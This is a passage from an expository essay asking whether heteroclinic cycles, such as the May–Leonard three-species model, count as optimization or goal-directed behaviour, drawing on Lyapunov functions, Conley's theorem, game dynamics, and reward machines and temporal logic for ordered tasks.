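Hofbauer and Sigmund proved this for the May–Leonard model in 1988, and Gaunersdorfer proved a more general version. The average composition is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three species. While one species dominates, the point moves straight towards that species' corner, and it turns when the next species takes over. Its path approaches the sides of a smaller triangle, which it circles forever. *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) extends the result to cycles that connect periodic orbits instead of equilibria. The effect is fragile. *On Takens' Last Problem* notes that in Bowen's example, a standard cycle with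 two saddles, a small change to the equations that breaks the cycle also removes the effect.

Karabacak and Ashwin (2011), in *On statistical attractors and the convergence of time averages*, identify quantities whose averages do converge. A quantity's average converges if it is the same on every trajectory in the statistical attractor, the smallest closed set near which almost all trajectories spend almost all their time. For the three-species cycle, this attractor is just the three saddles. The total density is 1 at each saddle, so its long-run average is 1. But a quantity that is equal at every saddle can't be used to tell which species is dominant.

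The statistical attractor leaves out the connections, because the share of time the community spends on them shrinks to zero. It therefore contains even less information about the sequence than the circuit. Karabacak and Ashwin give an example with two saddles. Each saddle has a loop leading back to itself, and a heteroclinic cycle joins the two. The two loops, the cycle and their combinations make seven Milnor attractors, but there are only three statistical attractors: one saddle, the other, or both. A system that alternates between the saddles forever has the same statistical attractor as a collection of systems that each stay with one of them.

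According to *Observable Dynamics and the Generic Coincidence of Milnor, Statistical, and Physical Attractors* (2025), the two kinds of attractor coincide in all but exceptional systems. Systems with heteroclinic cycles, which need a special constraint to persist, are among the exceptions.

Noise restores steady averages by keeping the visits to each state from growing longer. In the symmetric three-species model, each species then dominates a third of the time. But the same would be true if the order were reversed, or if the community jumped at random among the three states. Even a community at rest in an equal mixture would have nearly the same average densities.

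Counting visits works better than measuring time. The share of visits to saddle 1 that lead next to saddle 2 is 100 per cent without noise and practically 100 per cent with weak noise. This share is a steady average that includes the order of the states, because it describes pairs of successive states, which are short pieces of trajectory.

### Targets chosen after the fact

One objection to letting a target be a set of trajectories is that every system would then reach one, namely the trajectory it follows. *Defining optimization* compares this with the argument that any series of choices maximises some utility function. Dovetail doesn't consider the objection serious, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

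The order of the states is a target, but the exact trajectory is not, because a target must be robust. Adding a few individuals of the next species makes that species take over sooner, and the community never returns to its original timing.

A more careful opponent could collect the trajectories that follow from every starting state and every push, and call the collection the target. This target is robust by construction. The requirement that a target be small rules it out in many cases, but someone could still pick an arbitrary small collection to fit whatever a particular system does.

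Suppose a target must have a short description that someone wrote before the system ran. The description "1, 2, 3, repeated" is the same length for ten visits as for a million. An arbitrary record of 100 visits to three saddles takes about 101 bits, because each visit after the first is a choice between two saddles and takes one bit. A record copied from the system afterwards fails because it is long and comes too late.

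A noisy branching network partly meets the definition. "1, then 2, then 3 or 4, repeated" is a short description, and it excludes most alternatives. If any of the four species could follow any other, there would be 27 possible series of three visits after species 1, but the description allows only two. For an itinerant system whose order has no detectable pattern, the only short descriptions are ones like "it visits the ruins in some order", which exclude almost nothing.

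A short description is not enough to define a target. "One species is usually dominant" is short, but it holds for the cycle, its reverse and many communities that never rotate. The description must also exclude most possible sequences, which is the earlier requirement that a target be small, applied to sequences instead of states.

The description must not refer to the rule or the starting state either, because "whatever these equations do from this start" is a short description of any deterministic trajectory, including that of Flint's billiard balls. A description that leaves out the starting state has to fit the trajectories from many starting states, which makes robustness a requirement again.

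The length of a description also depends on the language used. Someone could name a long irregular sequence and then describe it in one word. Fixing the vocabulary in advance prevents this, but a description may still be shorter in one reasonable vocabulary than in another. The difference has a fixed limit, so it matters little for a pattern that repeats hundreds of times but can be decisive for a chain of four states that runs once.

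For such a short chain, writing down the order in advance matters more than the chain's length. Four different states out of 20 can occur in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 orders, so even one run that matches the prediction is unlikely to be luck. Several matching runs from different starting states would also show that the order is robust to the starting state.

The test therefore answers the objection for heteroclinic sequences, as long as it supplements size and robustness rather than replacing them. Passing the test does not make a target interesting, since "the ball goes to the bottom" is also a short description.

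### When an attractor counts as a goal

Flint identifies targets with attractors, so both the ball and the circuit of three species qualify. Researchers who start from the idea of a goal have often wanted a stricter condition, usually because a pendulum returns to rest as reliably as many systems reach their goals, yet it isn't directed at a goal the way a woodpecker hunting for grubs is. *Goal-directed systems and the good*, by Bedau, calls this the equilibrium problem and explains the difference by appealing to value. On such a view, the community's rotation would count as a target only if it were good for something.

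Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, solves the problem differently, by interpreting a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. The dynamics automatically compensate for any deviation within the basin of attraction, without a conscious intention or a cause that acts from the future. "Equilibrium" here means thermodynamic equilibrium, a state that persists without a supply of energy. A saddle with species 1 alone is an equilibrium only in the sense that the species' density is constant. The organisms still feed, reproduce and die, and they would disappear without resources. The circuit therefore meets Heylighen's condition of being far from equilibrium, while the ball at the bottom of the valley does not.

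In *Goal-directedness*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn allow a goal to be a set of acceptable states, but they require a goal-directed system to intervene actively to reach and maintain it. The three-species community has no controller that, like a thermostat, monitors its distance from the circuit and acts to reduce it. The community would therefore not be goal-directed if intervention requires a controller. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) set a weaker requirement in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*. They count predator-prey dynamics as negative feedback, because more predators mean fewer prey, which in turn means fewer predators.

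They also allow a goal to be "a stable pattern in time", which persists while the system keeps changing. This fits a repeating sequence better than any definition based on states. But they add that a goal lowers entropy by making some states more probable than others, and a repeating sequence may lower only the entropy of the transitions between states. If each of the three species is dominant for a third of the time, a record of the dominant species has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. That is the maximum for three states, so the record shows no sign of a goal. Once the present dominant species is known, however, the next one is practically certain, and its entropy is close to zero, compared with 1 bit if the other two were equally likely.

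Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* treats goals as transient attractors within a larger network of means and ends that maintains the organism. Each saddle in a heteroclinic cycle would then be a passing goal, and the whole circuit would not have to be a single goal. But an attractor in the usual sense draws in a positive volume of starting states, and the set of states that converge to a saddle has zero volume. The proposal works for saddles only if attraction means an approach over a limited time.

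Dovetail tends to accept attractors as optimizers, a consequence that Bedau and Heylighen try to avoid, but regards agents as the more interesting class. Altair explains in *About this wiki* that this is the group's opinion in a field where researchers agree on very little. *Defining optimization* concedes that most attempts at a definition would count any trajectory in a basin of attraction as optimization, and that very simple systems with attractors are poor examples of what interests people about optimization. By Dovetail's standard, the three-species cycle is an optimizer, but an uninteresting one, because each takeover requires only that the next species have a positive growth rate.

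## Is anything maximised along the way?

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley loses height as it goes, so height is the quantity it minimises. Flint's definition of optimization requires only convergence, not a quantity of this kind. The three-species model does have one, which falls as the community approaches the heteroclinic cycle. But it is zero everywhere on the cycle, and no other quantity could fall all the way round.

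### A quantity that falls during the approach

The quantity is V = P/S³, where P is the product x₁x₂x₃ and S is the total density x₁ + x₂ + x₃. *Determine dynamical behaviors by the Lyapunov function in competitive Lotka-Volterra systems* (Tang, Yuan and Ma, 2012) works out how V changes for any choice of the two coefficients α and β, which are 1.3 and 0.8 in the worked example. Below, Q stands for x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ and γ for α + β − 2.

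The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Adding the three species' rates per head gives

(dP/dt)/P = 3 − (1 + α + β)S = 3 − (3 + γ)S.

Adding the three equations themselves gives

dS/dt = S − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − (α + β)Q = S(1 − S) − γQ,

because the sum of the squares is S² − 2Q. The growth rate of V is that of P minus three times that of S, so most terms cancel:

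(dV/dt)/V = −γ(S² − 3Q)/S.

The bracket S² − 3Q equals half of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)², so it is positive unless the three densities are equal. If the coefficients sum to more than 2, V falls whenever all three species are present in unequal densities. If they sum to less than 2, V rises towards its maximum of 1/27, which occurs at equal densities, and the community settles there.

Near a saddle, S is close to 1 and Q is close to 0, so V shrinks at a rate of γ, or 0.1 in the worked example. This agrees with the earlier finding that the next species grows at 0.2 while the displaced one declines at 0.3. Over the first three stays, V falls by factors of about 32, 180 and 2,400. Midway through a hand-over, when two species share the habitat equally, V falls about a quarter as fast as it does near a saddle.

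At least one species is always absent on the cycle, so V is zero throughout. V is also zero for any other community that lacks a species, such as a nearly empty habitat with a few individuals of species 1 and 2. V alone therefore shows only that, at any given time, at least one species is close to vanishing. Tang and colleagues complete the argument by showing that the total density then settles close to 1. They give the limit as exactly 1, which is an approximation because the total dips to about 0.976 midway through each hand-over.

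V contains no information about the order in which the species take over. Swapping α and β reverses that order, but V still falls at the same rate in every state because its rate of change depends on α and β only through their sum.

### Why nothing can fall all the way round

No function of the state can fall along every connection in a heteroclinic cycle, because it would have to return to saddle 1 with a lower value than it started with, and it has only one value there. Bolelli and colleagues use this argument to show that a system with a strict Lyapunov function, one that falls everywhere except at equilibria, has no heteroclinic cycles. It has no periodic orbits either, for the same reason. A continuous function that never rises can exist, but it must be constant round the loop, as V is.

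Conley's theorem extends this to every system with a closed and bounded state space. It relies on a loose notion of return called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if, starting there, one can return by following the system's motion and occasionally making a small jump. *α-Rank* (2019) gives the exact condition that such a route must exist however small the jumps have to be and however long one has to follow the motion between them.

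A trajectory on a heteroclinic connection never returns to where it was, because it takes infinitely long to reach the next saddle. But a tiny jump near that saddle puts it on the next connection, and in a cycle of three saddles, three such jumps bring it back. Every state on the cycle is therefore chain recurrent, and chains join any two of them in both directions. Mathematicians call a set of states joined in this way a chain component.

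Conley proved that there is always a function of the state that is constant on each chain component and falls along every trajectory elsewhere. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes the result as splitting the dynamics into a recurrent part and a part that behaves like motion down a slope. With coefficients of 1.3 and 0.8, the chain components of the three-species model are the empty habitat, the balanced mixture and the heteroclinic cycle. Conley's function falls everywhere else, including in a sparse, still-growing community of two species, where V stays at zero.

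A chain component can be much larger than a loop. *Stability of oscillations in the spatially extended May-Leonard model* (2025) shows that when the coefficients sum to exactly 2, closed orbits fill the region between the balanced mixture, where V is 1/27, and the heteroclinic cycle, where V is 0. Small jumps lead from each orbit to its neighbours, so the entire triangle of mixtures with a total density of 1 is one chain component, and Conley's function is constant on it.

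### Cyclic dominance and cyclic preference

The argument about saddles also applies to a person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because each option would need a higher score than the one before, and A would end up needing a higher score than itself. Philosophers and economists call such preferences intransitive. The three species displace one another in the same pattern, so one might say the community has intransitive preferences.

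But the person compares the same three options throughout, whereas the species compete in conditions that change with each takeover. Species 2 has the advantage while species 1 fills the habitat, but species 3 has it once species 2 has taken over. It is therefore consistent for every takeover to go to the species that grows faster at that moment.

A loop of improvements can arise even when everyone's preferences are transitive. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) uses a diagram called a preference graph. Each node is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and an arrow runs from one combination to another if a single player can make that switch without doing worse. In the game of matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same face and player 2 wins if they differ. Starting from two heads, player 2 gains by switching to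 tails, then player 1 gains by switching to tails, then player 2 gains by switching back to heads, and then player 1 gains by doing the same. The graph is a loop of four arrows, although each player consistently prefers winning to losing. The square with two populations has the same structure, since each side is a change in only one population.

The comparison also leaves out how strongly each species dominates the next. This determines whether the three keep displacing one another or settle into a stable mixture, as they do with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.8. Another difference is that a trader could take all the money of someone with intransitive preferences by charging a small fee for each exchange, while the community loses nothing comparable by cycling.

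### When the chosen states rule out a cycle

Winnerless competition needs asymmetric inhibition, because a Lotka–Volterra network with symmetric inhibition has a Lyapunov function. Bolelli and colleagues found that in another common class of neural models, the states chosen for the sequence can impose the symmetry by themselves. The equations are

dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + b),

where each component of x is the activity of one population of neurons, measured from a baseline, W contains the strengths of the connections and b contains constant positive inputs. The function σ increases with its input, levels off at both ends and is zero when its input is zero.

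The simplest case shows how this happens. Suppose that pattern i, in which population i is active at a level aᵢ and all others are at zero, has to be an equilibrium for every i. Population k can stay at zero in pattern i only if its total input is zero, so Wₖᵢaᵢ + bₖ = 0 and

Wₖᵢ = −bₖ/aᵢ.

The inhibition has to cancel the constant input exactly, so its strength cannot be adjusted. If all the inputs are equal and so are all the activity levels, every population inhibits every other by the same amount, and nothing in the connections favours population 2 over population 3 as the successor of population 1. If the inputs or activity levels differ, dividing each row k of W by aₖbₖ still gives a symmetric matrix, with entries −1/(aₖaᵢ) off the diagonal. This symmetry gives the network an energy function like Hopfield's, which falls until the network reaches an equilibrium.

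In the Lotka–Volterra model, by contrast, a silent neuron stays silent whatever its input, so the inhibition can be above or below 1 and can set the order.

The full theorem covers n populations and n patterns, and several populations may be active in the same pattern. The patterns must be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and each population must have the same level in every pattern where it is active. The population weights that make the weighted total activity equal to 1 in every pattern must also all be positive. The patterns (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) fail this last condition because their weights are 1, −1 and 1. The connections these patterns determine lack the required symmetry, but this does not show that those connections produce a cycle.

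Small changes to the connections do not restore the sequence. Bolelli and colleagues prove that, under mild further conditions, no periodic orbit or heteroclinic cycle can then visit two of the chosen patterns. But networks of this class can oscillate. Three populations with equal inputs, each strongly inhibiting the next in a ring, approach a periodic orbit unless their activities all start equal. This network has only one equilibrium, so its oscillation is not a series of visits to resting states.

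In an earlier simulation, three groups of neurons seemed to follow a limit cycle through a heteroclinic channel. The theorem would rule out that cycle if the three states with one active group were exact equilibria. Nobody had established that they were, so the simulation may well be right. A brain may also pass through patterns that are not exact equilibria, and the theorem does not apply to those.

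### Value as the frequency of visits

In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao draw a different conclusion from the fact that no quantity can keep rising all the way round a loop. They argue that the usual notion of value is too narrow to describe living things. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the future reward, or the negative of the future cost, and a good policy moves towards higher value. They object that a policy that only climbs a value function ends at a peak and stays there. Such a policy describes "agents who would optimally do nothing", whereas animals eat, rest, explore and eat again.

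They start from the motion instead. Suppose a system subject to noise has settled into a steady pattern of behaviour, in which it visits state x with a long-run probability density p(x). Friston and Ao define the value of x as ln p(x), so the most valuable states are those that the system visits most. They write the average motion as

f = Γ∇ln p + Q∇ln p,

where ∇ln p is the direction in which value rises fastest and Γ is the strength of the noise. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, which in two dimensions means that it turns this direction through a right angle. The first term climbs towards higher value, and the second circulates along contours of equal value. Without the second term and with very weak noise, the system would end at a peak. Friston and Ao call policies that include circulation itinerant.

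Their example is a car in a valley whose lowest point is at position −0.5. The car has to park on the hillside at position 1, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The car's controller has a model of how the car ought to move. Cost acts as negative friction in this model, so the model predicts that the car will speed up where cost is positive and brake where it is negative. The controller then uses the engine to make the real motion match the prediction.

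In the first version, cost is about +1 almost everywhere and negative only within 0.23 of the parking place, where it falls to −31. The car rocks back and forth until it reaches the parking place, then stays there. It needs no trial runs or value function, although Friston and Ao assume it has already learned the shape of the valley.

The second version adds satiety, a variable z that rises while cost is negative and otherwise decays. From their formula, cost changes with satiety as follows:

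| Satiety z | Cost at the bottom of the valley | Cost at the parking place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −31 |
| 1 | 0 | −16 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1 |

When satiety is low, the bottom of the valley is unstable and the car moves to the parking place on the slope. Satiety then rises until the braking there is too weak to hold the car, which rolls down and rests at the bottom. Once satiety has decayed, the car returns to the parking place.

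Friston and Ao compare this to winnerless competition, but the resemblance is loose. A saddle repels the state along one direction the whole time the state is near it, whereas the bottom of the valley attracts the car while satiety is high and repels it only after satiety has fallen.

### Does this make every steady behaviour optimal?

Friston and Ao accept that, by this definition, valuable states are simply the ones an agent frequents, and they even calculate value and cost for the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. By the same definition, a broken thermostat that keeps a room at 35 degrees makes 35 degrees the most valuable temperature. But if every steady system maximises value by definition, we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it does so. The definition also needs long-run frequencies, which an attracting heteroclinic cycle without noise does not have.

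With noise, value is defined but does not rise all the way round the cycle. Friston and Ao derive that the average motion never lowers value. On a closed loop, value would then have to be constant, and the system would have to visit every part of the loop equally often. At a noise level of 10⁻⁶, the three-species community spends about 69 of every 87 units of time near a saddle. When it leaves, it moves from states it visits often to states it visits rarely, so its value falls. The derivation assumes that the circulating motion neither bunches up nor spreads out (zero divergence), which is false for motion that bunches up near saddles.

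The objection to ordinary value functions is also too strong. A fixed objective can favour endless motion if it gives a reward on every lap. For example, suppose a messenger going round a ring of three stops earns a reward of 1 for each move from stop 3 to stop 1, and nothing for other moves or for waiting. Each move of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.9. The best policy is to keep going round, which gives stops 1, 2 and 3 values of 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Value rises from stop 1 to stop 3 and falls on the move back to stop 1, but the policy still maximises the total discounted reward.

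We can treat satiety the same way. Being hungry at the parking place is a different state from being sated there. An observer who recorded only the car's position would miss this difference and find no consistent goal, since the car drives to the parking place and later leaves it. Once the state includes satiety, cost is a fixed function of the state, and one can look for the policy with the lowest average cost. The car's wandering is therefore compatible with an ordinary objective, though Friston and Ao concede that their scheme is less efficient than optimal control at reducing total cost. Hidden variables invented afterwards could make any behaviour look optimal, but adding satiety is legitimate because its equation is specified in advance.

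In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) later described the connection with goals more cautiously. They write that a system on a heteroclinic cycle will look as if it is seeking out one fixed point after another and, if each point carries a reward, as if it is maximising the number of rewards. Their learning method, which they illustrate with a small arcade game, keeps the transitions that form closed routes through rewarded states and excludes those that lead to punished ones. The agent always takes the shortest path to the nearest goal. The number of steps remaining falls until the agent reaches that goal, then jumps up again, so each leg has an ordinary objective even though the whole route is a loop.

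Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, show that how often a network visits each state may reveal little about the order of the visits. In their networks, the connection from unit i to unit j can differ from the connection from j to i. The long-run frequencies depend only on the sum of the two, while the difference produces the circulating motion and the sequences. Reversing the circulation therefore doesn't change the value of any state, in Friston and Ao's sense. Spisak and Friston note that this relies on the circulating part having zero divergence.

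### Recurrent sets as the outcome of a game

Game theorists have a similar disagreement about what counts as the result of play. The traditional answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. But players who learn from experience may never reach it.

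The three-species model contains this game exactly. If α = 1 + a and β = 1 − a, and the total density has settled at 1, the equations reduce to

dxᵢ/dt = a·xᵢ(xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁).

This is the replicator dynamic for rock-paper-scissors with a stake of *a*. Each strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The population circles the Nash equilibrium forever without getting closer.

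In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose the chain recurrent set, instead of the Nash equilibrium, as the outcome of a game. A game then has an outcome only when combined with a rule for how players learn. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), they focus on stable recurrent points, which are states that play is likely to revisit infinitely often. A Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises is a special case of these points.

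Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no learning rule that meets a few minimal conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* describes a game in which every such rule fails. Its equilibria form a closed, six-sided path in four-dimensional space. Under any such rule, either some starting states lead to cycling or to something other than a Nash equilibrium, or the players leave an equilibrium they have reached. The game is unusual, since most games do not have a continuous path of equilibria, but a single counterexample is enough to prove the result.

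Recurrent sets can be too large to predict anything. According to *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which the players use all their strategies, every possible state is recurrent. In rock-paper-scissors, the proposed outcome is therefore the entire triangle of mixtures. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) points out that general dynamical systems can also have infinitely many such sets, with no limit to their complexity.

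Preference graphs make the problem more manageable. A sink equilibrium is a group of strategy combinations in which each can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group. In *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, Biggar and Shames (2023) proved that the replicator dynamic always has final chain components, which chains cannot leave, and that each contains a sink equilibrium. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) reports that researchers had already used sink equilibria in 2019 to approximate attractors when ranking the strength of game-playing algorithms.

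Biggar and Papadimitriou developed a test for whether play that starts near a given cycle of strategy combinations will keep following it. The test uses the eigenvalues of a matrix and runs in polynomial time. It gives the same answer for the replicator dynamic and for players who always move towards their best response. Most of the stable cycles attract an open set of starting states without being asymptotically stable. A cycle that is also a sink equilibrium is asymptotically stable whatever the exact payoffs.

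The test starts from a sequence, so it accounts for the order of play, which a recurrent set leaves out. Shapley described the first such cycle in 1964, in a game with two players and three strategies each. Play moves away from the only Nash equilibrium and approaches a loop of six strategy combinations. Kleinberg and colleagues later found that, in a family of three-player games, payoffs on such a loop can exceed those at the Nash equilibrium by any amount. Each player only adjusts to what the others are doing, without trying to raise the average payoff round the loop. In other games, the same kind of adjustment could leave all the players worse off.

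## What this says about agents that act in many steps

A heteroclinic cycle resembles a task with several steps. Someone making dinner fetches the ingredients, cooks them and serves the meal, spending a while on each step before moving to the next. One could therefore read each subgoal as a saddle, which the agent approaches from most directions and later leaves along one. The activities would be the competitors, with cooking growing from a very low level while fetching dominates, until cooking takes over.

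Two better-known accounts explain the same behaviour. An agent may store a plan, a list of steps with a marker for the current one. Or it may pursue one final goal, such as a hot meal on the table, and choose whatever action brings it closer. If nothing disturbs them, all three agents fetch, cook and serve in the same order, so we can't tell them apart just by watching.

An advantage of the saddle account is that the agent moves on by itself, whereas a true attractor would hold it at the first subgoal until something pushed it out. But when the agent moves on doesn't depend on whether the step is finished. With a growth rate of 0.2 and noise of 10⁻⁶, cooking lasts about 69 units of time, so if the potatoes need 100 units, the agent stops cooking them too early. A designer could have a sensor detect when each step is finished and trigger a pulse to the next activity, as in an excitable network,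 but then the states would no longer need to be saddles.

### Moving an agent from the first step to the third

Suppose an experimenter interrupts each agent while it is fetching and moves it straight to serving, with raw food on the plate. In a bare cycle, where the activities affect only one another, this means making serving dominant and fetching rare. The agent serves the raw food, which spoils the meal, and then continues in the usual order, fetching more ingredients and cooking, without going back for the step it missed. With the rates of the three-species model, cooking declines at a rate of 0.3 while serving dominates, so any remaining tendency to cook fades.

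If the plan-follower's marker still points to fetching, the agent returns to that step and works through the rest of the list. If the experimenter moved the marker too, the agent serves the raw food. The goal-pursuer looks at the food and cooks it, because a raw meal is not the outcome it pursues.

A second trial, with food that is ready to eat, separates the goal-pursuer from the plan-follower that goes back:

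| Agent | Food is raw | Food is ready to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cycle | serves it, then starts a new round | serves it, then starts a new round |
| Plan-follower, marker left at fetching | fetches, cooks and serves | fetches, cooks and serves |
| Plan-follower, marker moved to serving | serves it | serves it |
| Goal-pursuer | cooks it, then serves it | serves it |

This could serve as a behavioural test, but it would not identify the mechanism, because a bare cycle and a repeating plan whose marker has moved respond identically. Timing might distinguish them. A weak early pulse to the next activity shortens a stay at a saddle, but it would not affect a plan-follower that waits for a step to finish.

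A cycle that responds to sensory input could also appear to pursue a goal. Suppose the sight of raw food raises cooking's growth rate at the serving saddle from −0.3 to 0.5, while fetching still grows at 0.2. Unless fetching has a large head start, cooking takes over and the agent does the step it missed. With ready-to-eat food, the rate stays at −0.3 and the agent just serves the food. The test therefore shows whether the outcome affects the behaviour, but not how.

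Going back for a missed step doesn't show whether an agent is following a stored plan or has a goal that includes the order of the steps. Someone performing a tea ceremony may go back for a missed step even if the tea would taste the same without it, because the ceremony itself is the goal.

### Decisions at saddles and designed switching

Rabinovich and colleagues used saddles as decision steps in their 2008 model. A player has 100 units of time and earns a reward for every state it passes through. The model has 15 competing modes of activity and 15 choices. When the trajectory comes within 0.1 of a saddle, the player takes the option with the highest growth rate, which leads away from the saddle fastest. To do well, the player must visit as many saddles as possible and avoid getting stuck in a stable state before time runs out.

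They predicted that an intermediate amount of noise would be best. In simulations of 1,000 games at each noise level, the average reward did peak at an intermediate level. With less noise the player lingered at the saddles, and with more it visited fewer of them. The sequences varied least from game to game at a noise level slightly below the one with the highest average reward.

The prediction is based on the logarithmic rule for residence times. With a growth rate of 1, for example, the player has time for about 14 steps if the noise is 10⁻³ but only 7 if it is 10⁻⁶. But the rule describes noise added to the activities, whereas the simulated noise multiplied them, so the rule is only a rough guide to the result.

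A bigger reservation is that the reward counts steps regardless of what they achieve. At the best noise level, many games either ended quickly or fell into a repeating loop that lasted until time ran out, and the loops scored well. The model shows how noise can set the pace of a series of choices, but those choices need not achieve anything.

In *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020) designed the steps and their order separately. They simulated a network of 1,500 units, 1,000 of them in a chaotic part, whose task was to draw a different curve for each input symbol. Their method has three steps:

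1. They recorded the path that the untrained network happened to take after each symbol, then adjusted half of the connections in the chaotic part until the network repeated that path for about a second from different starting states. A separate readout converted each path into a curve.
2. They added a classifier that reads the network's state and feeds back the next symbol, and trained it on a repeating sequence, so that the network could run through the sequence without outside input.
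3. They trained the classifier on random sequences instead, to produce chaotic itinerancy.

After the second step, the network could repeat A-B-C, switching every two seconds, or a sequence of ten symbols, switching every half second. It returned to its original trajectory after a small disturbance, and its largest Lyapunov exponent was close to zero, so it was following a limit cycle. It also learned A-B-C-B, where the symbol after B depends on the symbol before B. The network's state evidently retained enough information about the previous symbol for the classifier to distinguish the two occurrences of B.

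After the third step, the exponents were positive. Runs that started from slightly different states produced the same symbols for about ten seconds and then diverged, but every run kept drawing the curves accurately. The transition frequencies were close to the intended ones, with some errors. The sequence became periodic if the intended switches were too frequent, and training became unstable if they were too far apart. The runs have to diverge enough to make the next symbol unpredictable but stay similar enough for the classifier to detect when to switch.

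Changing only the classifier makes the same trained network produce the same drawings in a new order, so the order is easy to retarget in Flint's sense. But how one drawing turns out cannot make the next one fail, so the displacement test would require a task whose steps depend on one another.

In some robots, failure affects the switching between behaviours. *General Principles of Neurorobotic Models Employing Entrainment and Chaos Control* describes a model by Shim and Husbands in which the controller becomes more chaotic while the robot is stuck in an unsuccessful behaviour, and less chaotic once it finds an adequate one. Without this feedback, an agent leaves a saddle whether or not its current behaviour is working.

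### Goals that stop attracting

Barandiaran and Rama, who treat goals as transient attractors, give two reasons for not equating goals with ordinary attractors. If a goal were wherever an agent ends up, the agent could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal also stops attracting the agent once it is achieved, which an ordinary attractor does not. They mention heteroclinic orbits and chaotic itinerancy as possible models but leave the mathematics open.

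Their account sets three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The first is initiation, meaning that the goal must shape the behaviour from its early stages. A person who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, but does bend down to pick it up. The second is corrective execution, meaning that the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and change its method if something blocks the way. The third is meaningful termination. After success the agent must move on to something that fits its other goals, and after failure it must adjust, try another way or give up in a way that affects what it does next.

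A saddle partly meets the first requirement. Once cooking begins to grow, the trajectory heads for the cooking saddle, so the saddle influences the behaviour before the agent gets there. But cooking begins because fetching has lasted long enough, even if the cupboard was empty. The saddle also corrects disturbances in its stable directions, but a disturbance towards the next activity grows. A single cycle also offers no alternative method.

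It fails the third requirement, because the agent leaves in the same way whether it has succeeded or failed. Barandiaran and Rama's examples of blind repetition include a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme. A bare cycle that keeps serving raw food would be another example.

A branching network could come closer if the result of each step influenced which branch it took. Barandiaran and Rama also require goals to be part of larger goals, up to maintaining the agent's whole way of behaving. Von der Gracht and Lohse's hierarchical networks have several levels, but their top level moves on whether or not the lower one has finished.

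Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a well-known mistake infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again.

On this account, the infants are pursuing a goal but err because they coordinate it poorly with a practised movement. In other experiments that fit this explanation, infants do better if they search standing up instead of sitting, and they make no robust error when they only have to look. An agent that fails the displacement test may therefore still have a goal, so an experimenter should vary the required movement as well as the food.

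### Writing the order into an objective

The messenger on the ring of three stops earned its reward for a move, not for being at a stop. A reward that depends only on the stop cannot make the same direction better from every starting point. Suppose stops 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the messenger can go round in the order 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2. Each lap collects the same total in either direction, but with discounting, the better direction is the one that collects the larger rewards sooner. From stop 1, the order 1, 2, 3 is better only if r₂ > r₃. The same direction is better from stop 2 only if r₃ > r₁, and from stop 3 only if r₁ > r₂. All three conditions together would require r₂ > r₃ > r₁ > r₂, which is impossible.

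A reward of 1 for each move from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 solves this problem, but rewards for moves are not enough to make the repeating sequence A-B-C-B better than every alternative. Its four moves are those of two shorter loops, A-B and C-B, so its average reward per move is midway between theirs, and at least one of the loops does as well or better.

Adding memory to the state removes the difficulty. "At B, having come from A" and "at B, having come from C" are then different states, and each can have its own rewarded move. (Satiety did the same for Friston and Ao's car.)

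*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action. For example, no such reward can make "always go left" and "always go right" the only best policies, because if both are best from every starting state, so is a policy that goes left in some states and right in others.

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that changes state in response to events and issues rewards. For dinner, it could have three states, one each for fetching, cooking and serving, and give a reward when the agent serves in the third. If someone moves the agent from fetching to serving, the machine stays in the cooking state until the agent cooks. An agent that maximises this reward goes back and cooks, even if the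 food is ready to eat. If the machine instead reset after a wrong step, the agent would have to start again, so the designer decides what counts as a repair.

Temporal logic describes the order with a formula about the whole trajectory. G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not", and p U q means that q eventually happens and p holds until then. The obvious formula for "A, then B, then C, repeatedly" is

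G F (A ∧ F (B ∧ F C)),

which requires, again and again, an A with a B after it and a C after that. But the sequence A, C, B, repeated forever, also satisfies it, because B and C always come round again. If only one activity happens at a time, a formula that does fix the order is

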